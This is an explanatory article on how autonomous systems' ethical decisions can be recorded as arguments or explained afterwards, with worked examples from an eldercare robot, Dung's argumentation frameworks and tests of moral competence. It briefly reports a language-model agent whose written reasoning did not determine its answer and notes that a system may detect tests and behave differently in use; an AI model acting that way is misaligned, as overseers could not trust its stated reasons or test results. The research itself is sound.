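# Explaining autonomous systems' ethical decisions: recorded arguments and post hoc explanations

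## What is a recorded argument, and what is a post hoc explanation?

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that studies how to make machines behave acceptably toward people. Mitchell Waldrop coined the term in a 1987 magazine article, and researchers in the field held their first symposium in 2005. Some of the field's founders thought a machine should behave well and also be able to cite the principle behind its choice, because people would otherwise have little reason to trust it.

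*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes simulated and physical versions of a robot that cares for elderly people. Suppose the robot has reminded its patient to take a medicine, and the patient has refused. Its battery is full. The robot can warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer at once, remind the patient again, try to engage the patient, recharge, or go back to waiting for a task. It gives the warning, and the patient's daughter later asks why.

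Suppose a robot warns a patient instead of notifying the overseer. The recorded arguments are the ones that settled that choice. Notifying the overseer would reduce the risk of harm to the patient, but warning the patient would reduce it equally and intrude less on his autonomy, so the argument for notifying is defeated. No argument on record defeats the one for warning. A post hoc explanation is one that someone writes afterwards, such as "The robot gave a warning because your father's health matters and so do his wishes." This is shorter and kinder, and it may be true, but it doesn't explain how the two concerns led to a warning. His health alone would also support notifying the overseer, and his wishes alone would support leaving him in peace.

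An *argument-based record* is a stored account of the arguments for and against the available actions, the conflicts between those arguments and the rule that settled the conflicts. A *post hoc explanation* is an account that the system or a separate method produces after a decision. It need not match how the system reached the decision.

### Timing, and whether the decision follows

Whether a decision follows from an account is a separate question from when the account was produced, so we can't assume that an account from the time of the decision is the real one and a later one is a rationalisation. A decision follows from an account if another person, given only the account and its rules, could work out what the machine would do, including what it would do if one of the premises were different. The test includes changed premises because a vague enough account will fit almost any decision.

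All four combinations of answers occur.

An account of a decision can exist when the decision is made and also produce it. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hospital robot designed this way. The robot serves up to three patients in separate rooms on a limited battery, and it can only estimate whether a call is for a glass of water or a resuscitation. A robot that simply maximised expected utility might leave a dying patient to recharge for later emergencies, which Baum and colleagues thought would destroy people's trust in it. They therefore added ranked moral principles and used a single framework of arguments both to choose the action and to explain it. The design was worked through only on a toy example, but it is a clear case because the arguments are in place before the robot acts and the robot does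 what they support.

An account constructed later can also yield the decision. The eldercare robot ranks its actions using conditions under which one action is preferable to another, which it learned from ethicists' judgments about particular cases. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, conceded that this version could not explain its actions because too much of its knowledge was implicit. They then rebuilt its decisions as arguments and proved that the two procedures agree. An action can come first in the robot's ranking exactly when some acceptable set of arguments contains the argument for it, and if only one action can come first, the arguments single out that action.

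The proof covers every situation that the formal model can represent, which is much stronger than agreement on a sample of test cases. However, the robot sorted a list and did not go through the arguments. This makes no difference to someone who wants to know what the robot would have done if the patient had not refused, but it matters a lot to an engineer who suspects a bug in the sorting program, because the proof is about the model of the robot and a bug would make the robot differ from that model.

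Probably the least intuitive combination is an account written before a decision that does not follow from it. Many language-model agents write out their reasoning before they answer. In one case from *Project Ariadne* (2026), an audit of such agents, the experimenters altered the reasoning so that it started from a premise denying that humans cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97. A single case picked from the audit logs cannot establish how often this happens, and an agent that overrides a false premise may be giving the better answer. Still, anyone who predicted the answer from the altered reasoning would have been wrong. The paper's label for this behaviour is "post-hoc justification", although the text came before the answer, which shows how easily the question of when an account was written is confused with the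 question of whether the decision follows from it.

Finally, an account can come after the decision and not yield it. The sentence for the daughter is of this type, and so are some much more technical explanations. *Argumentative XAI* (Čyras, Rago and colleagues, 2021), a survey of explanation methods that use formal arguments, describes one that extracts rules from a group of neural networks and arranges the rules as arguments for or against an output. The mapping from networks to arguments is incomplete, so for some inputs the arguments may favour one output while the networks produce another.

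Čyras and colleagues divide the field into *intrinsic* explanations, in which arguments determine the decision, *complete post hoc* explanations, which represent a non-argumentative system exactly, and *approximate post hoc* explanations, which represent it partially. They add that the boundaries are not sharp and some methods are hybrids. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) keeps the same division. This division works well for systems built out of arguments or translated into them. It does not cover the language-model agent, whose written reasoning comes first and looks intrinsic but may not determine the decision. For such an agent, the timing of an explanation and its derivation have to be considered separately. Derivation matters more to anyone who wants to check a decision, because the late reconstruction of the eldercare robot is a better guide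 to what the robot will do than the early reasoning text was to the agent's answer.

### How arguments settle a choice

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to turn the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best into something a computer could run. In nonmonotonic reasoning, new information can overturn an old conclusion. Dung showed that most of the major formal approaches to such reasoning were special cases of one simple theory. The theory ignores what the arguments are about and uses only an *argumentation framework*, which is a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which.

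Dung's first example is a quarrel between two people, from countries at war, over whose government is blocking negotiations. The same pattern of attacks fits the eldercare robot, with some invented details:

- **A:** Notify the overseer, because the patient has refused a prescribed medicine.
- **B:** Do not notify the overseer, because the patient is entitled to refuse.
- **C:** The patient is confused this morning, so the refusal is not an informed one.

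A and B attack each other, since they recommend opposite things. C attacks B by removing its ground. Nothing attacks C.

A set of arguments *defends* an argument if, for every attacker of that argument, some member of the set attacks the attacker. So {C} defends A: the only attacker of A is B, and C attacks B. The *grounded extension* is the set of arguments that one accepts by starting with those that nothing attacks and repeatedly adding those that the accepted ones defend. If F(S) stands for all the arguments that a set S defends, the calculation takes three steps:

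1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set attacks nothing, so only an argument without attackers gets in.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. C deals with B, the one attacker of A.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. The set has stopped growing, and this is the grounded extension.

B stays out. It can hit back at A, but it has no reply to C. The accepted arguments favour notifying the overseer.

Now suppose someone adds **D:** the monitor that reported confusion gave the same reading yesterday, when a nurse found the patient lucid. D attacks C. The verdict does not switch to B, because A and B still attack each other even with C defeated. F(∅) is now {D}, and F({D}) is also {D}, so the grounded extension is {D}, which supports neither notifying nor holding back.

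Dung also defined a more permissive standard, the *preferred extension*, which is a set of arguments that contains no internal attacks, defends all its members, and cannot grow without losing one of those properties. The four arguments have two preferred extensions, {A, D} and {B, D}, one for each side of the standoff. The arguments and attacks alone therefore do not determine a decision. A record that others are to rerun must also include the standard of acceptance and, if that standard leaves a tie, whatever broke it. The grounded extension has a practical advantage here because every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty, so two people who apply it to the same record must get the same result.

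### What "accepted" means

An accepted argument has survived the recorded objections under a stated rule, but it may still be false. In the version with three arguments, C is in the grounded extension because nobody entered an objection to it. If the patient was lucid, then C is false and A depends on a false argument, even though the calculation is correct.

*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning: 25 years later*, a retrospective on Dung's paper of the same main title, distinguishes accepting from believing. For example, a person may accept a supreme court's decision without believing it. The comparison suits machines because a court, like a machine, can decide only on the information it is given.

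Some designers deliberately leave factual errors outside the argument's scope. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, propose a method for home assistants and social robots that builds arguments from each affected person's reasons and evaluates them with the grounded extension. They recommend entering facts as axioms, which no argument can attack, so that only moral matters, such as whether someone objects to a harm, can be challenged. This keeps disputes about values from becoming disputes about sensors, but it also means that no argument can stop a false fact from affecting the verdict. Liao and colleagues made the opposite choice in an extension of the eldercare robot. If the robot registers both a low battery and a full one, a separate set of arguments determines which perception it uses. This method catches contradictions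 but misses a wrong perception that nothing contradicts.

Objections can also be missing because the system has no way to express them. The eldercare robot works from ten yes-or-no perceptions, such as "refused medication" and "ignored warning", and none of them concerns the reason for a refusal. If the medicine makes the patient sick, that objection cannot enter the framework, so the argument for warning will survive.

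*TRACE* (2026) describes a format for the reasoning records of software agents and requires an agent to file a record before making any lasting change. It states that the scores computed from these records measure compliance with a declared policy, not the quality of the reasoning. A complete, well-formed record can contain a bad argument, and even a good argument may not morally justify the choice.

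### Logs, traces and argument records

Machines already store a great deal about what they do, and much of it contains no arguments. For the refused medicine, three kinds of store might hold the following:

| Kind of store | What it might hold |
|---|---|
| Log of sensor data and actions | The time of the reminder, a recording of the patient's reply, the time and wording of the warning, the battery level |
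| Trace of the computation | Four perceptions set to true (reminder due, reminder given, medicine refused, battery full); scores for six actions on seven duties; the sorted order: warn, notify, wait for a task, charge, engage, remind |
| Argument-based record | An argument for each serious option; the attack on notifying, from the premise that warning prevents as much harm and intrudes less; the standard of acceptance |

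The log has the longest history, since it derives from the flight recorder. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) drafted an open standard for a robot equivalent. The recorded data includes motor commands, touch and infrared readings, camera frames and sound clips, each with a date and time. When the memory is full, the newest entry overwrites the oldest. The draft also has a field for a "robot decision code and reason", which consists of a four-character code followed by free text and, like nearly all the operational fields, is optional. Winfield and colleagues say that the recorder should ideally hold the reasons for decisions, but the standard doesn't specify what a reason must contain. A robot could therefore comply with it and store no reason, or store a phrase from which no decision follows.

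A trace goes further because it includes the steps between the sensors and the action, but it can be hard to follow. Early expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to problems such as diagnosis, explained their decisions by putting the rules they had used into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explanation, this proved inadequate, and developers began to add arguments for why a particular decision was right. Liao and colleagues argue that in machine ethics, too, a chain of deductions may be transparent to some readers but will stay opaque to others. They also cite a 1995 experiment by Ye and Johnson, in which justifications changed users' attitudes to an expert system more than traces did. This is weaker support than it looks, because a bad but persuasive explanation could also change attitudes. The 2019 review warns that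 justification can turn into persuasion.

Records made for each decision also help an investigator reconstruct the sequence of decisions behind an accident, whereas post hoc methods explain one output of one model at a time. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) compares the two on a simulated warehouse robot. Recording took about 0.1 milliseconds per decision cycle, and the records scored far higher on auditability. The higher score is unsurprising because the post hoc methods were never meant to produce decision records, but the short recording time is useful to know, if it holds on real hardware.

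Each of the three stores is needed for a different question. Someone who doubts that the patient was confused needs the log, because only the monitor's readings and the recording of the patient's voice are evidence of whether C was true. Someone who suspects that the program broke its own rules needs the trace. The argument-based record is for someone who accepts the facts and agrees that the program followed its rules, but wants to know why it gave a warning instead of calling the overseer.

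## What does it take for a machine to justify a moral choice?

When the daughter asks why the robot gave a warning, she may want to know what led it to warn her father, or whether warning him was right. An *explanation* describes how or why a decision came about. A *justification* gives reasons why the decision is right or acceptable, whether or not those reasons produced it.

This distinction rests on one between normative and motivating reasons, which is where most contemporary philosophers who write about reasons for acting begin, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not the agent acted on it. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which the agent acted. When a nurse brings a patient water because he is thirsty, his thirst is both, since it favours bringing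 the water and moved the nurse to bring it. The distinction becomes useful when the reason that favours an action is not the one that moved the agent.

### Good acts, bad reasons and borrowed reasons

People can do the right thing for a reason that doesn't support it. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) imagine someone who could buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. People are dying because they have no doctor, so giving is right, but this donor gives because most doctors have brown eyes. A machine can do this too. Suppose a delivery robot stops for a pedestrian on a narrow bridge because a collision might damage its parcel. Stopping is right, but the robot may not stop for a pedestrian on the way back, when it has no parcel to protect.

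An explanation can also be true while the action it explains is wrong. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) describe John, who suspects that he has a blood-borne disease. He donates blood because he knows that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. This is his real reason, and it makes sense given what he wants. But John also knows that his doctor could test him without putting anyone else at risk. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has a similar character, Galahad, whose false beliefs and crazy desires explain what he does but don't justify it.

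Babic and colleagues also describe a machine case, in which a simple, open algorithm manages a queue for donated organs. It uses factors that everyone accepts, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. A patient who asks why he dropped down the queue can get a faithful answer, and that answer shows him that the decision was unfair.

In the remaining case, the action is right and its defence is sound, but the reasons in the defence played no part in producing the action. Babic and colleagues consider a trial judge, formerly a prosecutor, who leans toward the police but writes an opinion that rests on good legal grounds. An appellate judge will normally assess those grounds, not the trial judge's psychology. The example supports their broader argument that justification matters more than transparency. The comparison is persuasive for the single ruling, which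 has sufficient legal support. It is less persuasive for later cases, because the next defendant may have the stronger legal case and will still face a judge who favours the police. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for a judge who took a bribe, so motives can matter even in court.

"It stopped to protect the pedestrian" is a fine justification for the delivery robot's stop but a false explanation of why it stopped. Anyone who relied on it to predict the robot's behavior on the return trip could get hurt.

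### Can a machine have motivating reasons?

So far we have assumed that something motivated the agent, which is open to doubt when the agent is a machine. Philosophers commonly explain actions by the agent's mental states, such as beliefs and desires, but *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) objects that AI agents are not known to have such states. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and argues that an optimising system cannot be governed by norms. On this view, people can judge the system by norms, but it only imitates commitment to them.

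*Against Coercion* (2026) takes the opposite side and uses an undemanding standard from the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. An agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and would act on it. According to the paper, current language models arguably show some of this responsiveness, since they could not handle demanding conversations without tracking what their users want.

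Neither answer would help the daughter much. A robot could meet the low standard without it being clear which consideration led to this warning. And even if optimising systems merely imitate moral commitment, some input still made the difference to the choice. So we can take a machine's motivating reason to be the consideration that caused its decision. Finding that cause doesn't require settling whether the machine has beliefs.

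A machine's own words are poor evidence that it has a mind. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, coin the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind coherent or emotional text, much as people see faces in clouds. A sentence that begins "I was worried about your father" encourages that perception.

Changing a system's circumstances gives better evidence of whether it is committed to a principle. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, ask whether a machine without consciousness could count as a person in the sense of the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls required citizens to act *from* principles of justice and not merely in accordance with them, which seems to call for an inner motive. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that Rawls was concerned with people who cooperate while it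 suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. Such people lack a commitment that survives a change of circumstances, and this kind of commitment can be tested. For example, experimenters could put a system in the majority in one simulated vote and in the minority in another, and see whether it keeps to the same principle.

The same method works on the delivery robot. Testers can send it across the bridge with and without a parcel, and put either a pedestrian or a fence post in its way. If it stops for the post when loaded and drives at the pedestrian when empty, it was protecting the parcel.

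Such tests can miss factors that affect a decision. If either the parcel or the pedestrian would make the robot stop, removing only one doesn't change its behaviour, even though the robot takes both into account. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar also acknowledge that a sophisticated system may detect a test and behave differently in use. I see a further difficulty with one mechanism they accept as a stand-in for human motives, a monitor that intercepts unacceptable proposals before the system acts.

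 Such a monitor makes the behaviour dependable, but it reveals nothing about what drives the proposals.

With language models, researchers can also alter the internal activity that corresponds to a premise and see whether the conclusion changes, which is evidence of whether the conclusion depended on that premise. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this science young. They also point out that humans do no better, since Kant thought nobody could be certain of having acted from duty, even in their own case. They think it unfair to demand from machines a proof that people can't supply. That is a reasonable reply to someone who would deny machines moral standing, but it has less force against an auditor, who can rerun the machine thousands of times and has no reason to settle for the evidence available about people.

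A designer can instead try to build in the right motivating reasons. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, writes that artificial agents "lack genuine motives in the human sense" and substitutes two properties for such motives. The agent must reliably take the morally relevant facts into account, and its design must bind it to act on the obligations it derives from them. If the design works, we can learn what moved the agent by checking which of its rules applied.

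### The metanormative account

Knoks and Slavkovik's August 2026 paper concerns agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The justification available for such an agent's decision is little more than the fact that it maximised the reward. Knoks and Slavkovik look for a better justification in metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what morality shares with other normative domains, such as self-interest.

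The following definitions come largely from the philosopher Pekka Väyrynen. A *normative explanation* is a true answer to why something has a normative feature, for instance why it is right to save a certain child. It does not explain how anyone came to save the child. A *justification* is, roughly, what makes a response to a situation one that "gets things right".

The donor who was thinking of brown eyes did the right thing, but by this account he did not get things right, because he responded to the wrong feature of the situation. Someone who defends a machine's decision afterwards may therefore be defending either its action or its response. Good reasons for the action are enough to defend the action, but defending the response also requires evidence that those reasons drove it.

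Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish overall verdicts, which take everything relevant into account, from the reasons that contribute to them. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner and on the way you see a child drowning. Overall, you ought to save the child. The child's danger outweighs your promise, but the promise still counts in favour of going to dinner and explains why you owe your friend an apology. Knoks and Slavkovik favour machines that can explain overall verdicts by citing such contributing reasons.

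A single reward signal makes a moral choice difficult to justify. If an agent earns 10 points for saving a child and loses 2 for breaking a promise, it receives 8 in total. An agent that did something mildly useful and broke no promise can also receive 8, so no one can tell from the total whether a promise was broken. Knoks and Slavkovik find a related fault in an earlier system that learned to play Pac-Man without eating ghosts. Its learned rewards mixed the aims of the game with the intended moral penalties, so there was no separate moral standard for judging its play.

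A machine can give a useful justification for a moral choice before anyone has settled which moral theory is correct. If someone asks why donating was right, "people are dying" is a good answer that both a utilitarian and a Kantian can accept. If they then ask why that counts in favour of donating, the answer has to come from a moral theory. A utilitarian will mention bad consequences and a Kantian will mention dignity. A machine that gives only the first kind of reason cannot answer someone who questions whether its reasons count at all.

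### What another party needs to reproduce a justification

Reasoning is *reproducible* if another party can rerun it from the stored inputs and rules and reach the same conclusion. For a moral choice, the record must include the facts, the norms, the priorities among the norms and a rule for drawing conclusions from them.

Dargasz's thesis contains a good case to try this on. A robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the river, where they will drown unless the robot rescues them, and the robot can knock people off the bridge by colliding with them. In a slightly simplified form, its record for one decision might be:

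- Facts: someone is drowning (D), someone else is standing on the bridge (B), and the robot cannot reach the swimmer in time without risking a collision (K).
- Norms: if D, rescue the swimmer. If B, do not push the person on the bridge.
- Priority: the duty to rescue outranks the duty not to push.
- Rule of inference: apply every norm whose condition is true. If the resulting duties cannot all be fulfilled, drop the lower-ranked one.

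D and B are true, so both duties apply. K makes them incompatible, and the priority removes the duty not to push. The robot must therefore go to the swimmer, even at the risk of a collision. Someone with only this record can also work out that, without K, both duties would stand and the robot would have to carry out the rescue without pushing anyone. K is easy to leave out of a record because it concerns what the robot can do rather than who is in danger, but omitting it changes the decision the record yields.

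*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) describes another architecture built on reasons and priorities, and claims that "reason-based inferences *are* explicit justifications". The inferences are explicit, but whether they justify anything depends on their inputs. Three changes to the bridge case show how a reproducible derivation can go wrong.

Suppose the figure in the water is a mannequin. The robot's camera still outputs D, the derivation runs as before, and everyone who repeats it gets the same result. But a normative reason is a fact, and nobody is drowning, so the robot had no normative reason to attempt the rescue, which endangered a pedestrian.

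Suppose the swimmer is real and only the priority is in question. Dargasz suggests that a robot that pushes someone off the bridge because it puts rescue first is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, and Dargasz acknowledges that intuitions shift with the chance of knocking the pedestrian in, the harm this would do and the chance of a safe rescue a little later. Rerunning the derivation cannot settle the disagreement, because every run uses the disputed priority. Knoks and Slavkovik criticise another system for ranking its values in one fixed order, since the standard view in philosophy is that the relative importance of two considerations can reverse from one situation to another. A fixed order is the easiest kind to reproduce, so a designer who wants reproducibility may favour a cruder morality. The designer can avoid this by writing down the conditions under which the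 order changes, but the record will then be longer and contain more to dispute.

Finally, in Dargasz's own example, the robot has never learned the norm about rescue. It detects the drowning person, derives no duty to rescue them, and carries on with its delivery. Each step is correct, so an auditor who checks only the steps will find no error. Someone has to notice that a consideration is missing, and in Dargasz's design a "moral judge" does this. The judge tells the robot that it had a reason to rescue the person, and the robot then adds the norm to its store.

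For Dargasz, an action is morally justifiable only if the agent has a comprehensive set of reasons, ranks them plausibly, and always acts on the result. The design is meant to guarantee the last condition, so the hard part is getting the reasons and their ranking right.

### Right answers and competence

A robot that has never learned to rescue people will still behave impeccably as long as nobody falls into the water. In a 2026 *Nature* paper on language models, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities distinguished *moral performance*, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In terms of reasons, a competent system's motivating reasons are also good normative reasons.

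Good outputs do not establish competence, a difficulty Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*. As Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) point out in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, a language model's architecture does not guarantee that the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to reflect. The bridge robot's rules may be bad, but they do produce its decisions if its design works. A language model can write a better argument than the robot's, but it may not have reached its verdict through that argument.

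The philosopher Joshua May, who co-wrote the *Nature* paper, described the remedies in the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service. Models have in effect memorised the standard moral test questions along with the experts' commentary, so testers need questions that the models have not seen. They should also vary the details. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it protects a surprise party, so a competent model should change its answer when that detail is added. It should not change its answer when the lie is moved from a Monday to a Tuesday, because the day is morally irrelevant. Its answer should also stay the same when the format of the question changes. The *Nature* paper cites a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had multiple-choice options or had to reply briefly in their own words.

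These experiments repeat the bridge experiments with a lie in place of the parcel. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, first posted in June 2025) provides some evidence that the distinction matters in practice. In that study, models outdid non-experts on standard moral vignettes, but several were worse than people at separating morally relevant features from irrelevant detail. Newer models may well do better on the same material.

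*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) defines the facsimile problem slightly differently, as imitation of moral reasoning without stable underlying commitments. Stability is easier to measure than the structure of a hidden process, but the two are different, since a model could imitate moral reasoning very consistently and a person who thinks hard about a new objection may change their mind.

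May and his co-authors do not expect even a clever test to remove every difficulty, because moral norms vary between cultures and domains. To test whether a model responds to the relevant considerations, someone has to decide which ones are relevant.

### To whom is a justification owed?

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that one person reasoning alone could not decide whether a moral choice is justified. Henselmans and colleagues recount that he distinguished *monological* justification, which a person works out alone and addresses to nobody in particular, from justification that addresses the people affected and lets them contest it. Rainer Forst, who works in the same tradition, thinks people have a right to justification. Drawing on both, Henselmans and colleagues hold that justifying a controversial choice requires taking responsibility for it, giving reasons and letting others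 challenge them.

By this standard the eldercare robot's record is monological. The patient could read it, rerun it and agree that the warning follows, but he could not add his own reason for refusing the medicine. The record also does not identify anyone who is answerable for the decision. The patient would need to persuade the person who chose to count a warning as a smaller intrusion than a call to the overseer, or the care home that bought the robot. Here the doubts about machine agency do matter in practice, because a robot that merely applies a ranking can hardly take responsibility for it.

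Addressing the explanation to the patient would be a limited improvement. Babic and colleagues argue that a morally sensible account can show respect to someone who has been refused care, even if it gives them no further recourse. They also recognise that justifications can placate people and suppress criticism. Habermas's demand guards against this better, because the people affected can answer back.

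Under a weaker version of the demand, a system predicts the objections that affected people would raise and tries to meet them in advance. This could work for a robot with only seconds to act. Henselmans and colleagues caution that language models' simulations of such exchanges still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation, and that Habermas wanted actual discussion with the people concerned. A system can predict objections when it makes a choice, and the people concerned can discuss the norms before and after.

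That discussion could take place within Dargasz's moral judge, which can be a group of the system's stakeholders. If the group included people who use the bridge, they could object to the ranking that puts them at risk and have it changed. In the prototype, the judge was a rule-based program.

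## How can a robot's moral decision be worked out and recorded as arguments?

The eldercare robot's warning is a good decision to work through in full because Liao and colleagues published all the numbers behind it. Repeating the calculation by hand reveals a few things that their record leaves out.

The formal model of the robot, the *value-driven agent*, has four parts: a vocabulary of perceptions, actions and duties; the situations the robot can be in; a table of scores for each situation; and a principle that ranks actions by their scores. The robot scores its possible actions, ranks them and performs the highest-ranked one.

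### From perceptions to scores

Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list the robot's ten perceptions. Two are whether the battery is low and whether it is full. Three are about the medicine: whether a reminder is due, whether the robot has given it and whether the patient has refused. The other five are whether the robot has warned the patient, whether he ignored the warning, whether he is engaged, whether there has been no interaction and whether he has been immobile for a long time. In the refused-medicine case, which Liao and colleagues label S1, the battery is full, all three perceptions about the medicine are true and the rest are false.

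A decision tree, which is a branching series of questions about the perceptions, turns them into scores. Each action gets a score on each of seven duties. A score of 2 means that the action satisfies the duty a great deal and 1 means that it satisfies it somewhat, while −1 and −2 stand for the same degrees of violation. The duties are to honour commitments, maintain readiness (largely a matter of battery charge), minimise harm to the patient, maximise good to the patient, minimise non-interaction, respect autonomy and prevent persistent immobility. These are the scores for S1:

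| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charge the battery | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| remind the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| engage the patient | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| warn the patient | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| notify the overseer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| seek a task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

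A positive number in the harm column is good for the patient, because it means the action satisfies the duty to minimise harm. Every row contains a negative number, so the robot will violate some duty whatever it does. Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, treat such duties as *prima facie* duties, each of which binds unless another overrides it. The robot therefore needs a way to decide which duty overrides which.

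The scores depend on the situation. In a second table, from the 2017 slides by Anderson and colleagues, reminding scores 1 on commitments and the other five actions score −1, presumably because the reminder is due and the robot has not given it yet. In that situation, the robot reminds the patient.

### How the robot learned to rank actions

Anderson and Anderson (2014) built GenEth, a program that learns rules from ethicists' judgments about pairs of actions. They rejected the simpler method of weighting the seven duty scores and adding them up because they had proved in earlier work that fixed linear weights could not capture how duties interact.

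In an example from Anderson and Anderson's paper on healthcare agents, a patient refuses his medicine and the agent can only choose whether to notify an overseer. They score notifying as (1, −1) on harm and autonomy, and not notifying as (−1, 1). If the ethicists prefer notifying, GenEth subtracts the scores for not notifying from those for notifying and stores the difference, (2, −2), as a positive case. It also stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as a negative case, which the finished principle must not endorse.

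GenEth starts learning from a rule that favours every action over every other. It then raises the rule's minimums until the rule covers no negative cases. If this leaves a positive case uncovered, GenEth adds another rule to cover it.

Anderson and Anderson trace these steps for a car that can take over from its driver. The car's duties at first are to prevent collisions, stay in lane and respect the driver's autonomy. In one case the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the ethicist says the car should not interfere. The difference between the two actions is (0, 0, 2). GenEth starts with the minimums (−2, −2, −2) and only has to raise the minimum for autonomy, which gives (−2, −2, −1).

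In another case the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist says that the car should take over. The difference between taking over and leaving the driver alone is (0, 2, −2). Under the rule from the lane change, leaving the driver alone would wrongly be preferable to taking over. GenEth ends up with two rules, (−2, −1, −1) and (−2, 1, −2). Under the second, an action is preferable if it is at least one point better on staying in lane, however much worse it is for autonomy.

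In the eldercare robot, each such rule is a *principle clause*: a learned list of minimum differences in duty scores that makes one action preferable to another. Liao and colleagues took ten of them from the 2018 eldercare paper by Anderson and colleagues:

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
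| u2 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| u3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u4 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u5 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u6 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u8 | 1 | −3 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |
| u9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u10 | −1 | −4 | 1 | −1 | −4 | −4 | −1 |

Write v(a, d) for the score of action a on duty d. A clause u favours action a over action b if

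v(a, d) − v(b, d) ≥ u(d) for every one of the seven duties d.

A single clause favouring action a over action b is enough to make a preferable, unless another clause favours b over a. In that case, neither action is preferable to the other.

Scores run from −2 to 2, so no difference can be lower than −4, and a minimum of −4 excludes nothing. Under u7, an action is preferred if it scores at least one point better on harm, no worse on immobility, at most one point worse on commitments and at most two points worse on good. Readiness, non-interaction and autonomy do not affect whether u7 applies.

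In the second score table, reminding scores two points higher on commitments than each of the other five actions, and clause u8 favours it over all of them. No clause favours another action over reminding, because every clause allows the favoured action to score at most one point lower on commitments. The ten clauses therefore reproduce the choice shown in the 2017 slides.

### Why warning beats charging

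To compare warning with charging in S1, subtract the charge row from the warn row and check the result against u7:

| | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| difference | 0 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| u7 minimum | −1 | −4 | 1 | −2 | −4 | −4 | 0 |

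Every difference meets its minimum, so u7 favours warning over charging.

For warning to be strictly preferable, the comparison must also fail in the other direction. Charging minus warning is (0, 1, −2, 0, 0, 1, 0). Eight of the ten clauses fail because they require a harm difference of at least 0, and here it is −2. The other two, u1 and u2, fail because they require an advantage on immobility, and charging has none. Warning is therefore strictly preferable.

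The same procedure gives the rest of the ranking. Warning beats notifying under u5, notifying beats seeking a task under u7, and seeking a task beats charging under u4. Engaging the patient comes fifth and reminding him again comes last.

### The ten arguments

Liao and colleagues express this ranking in *assumption-based argumentation*, a form of Dung's theory that also represents each argument's internal structure. An argument is a deduction that starts from assumptions and applies rules. One argument attacks another if it concludes the contrary of an assumption the other relies on. Here, each assumption is that an action's consequences, as scored in the table, are acceptable, and its contrary is that they are not.

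The model uses two kinds of rule. An *action rule* leads from "the consequences of warning are acceptable" to the conclusion "warn". The model creates one for each action that satisfies at least one duty, so reminding and engaging get none in S1. If no action satisfied any duty, every action would get one. A *principle rule* applies when a clause favours one action over another, and it leads from "the consequences of the favoured action are acceptable" to "the consequences of the other action are not acceptable".

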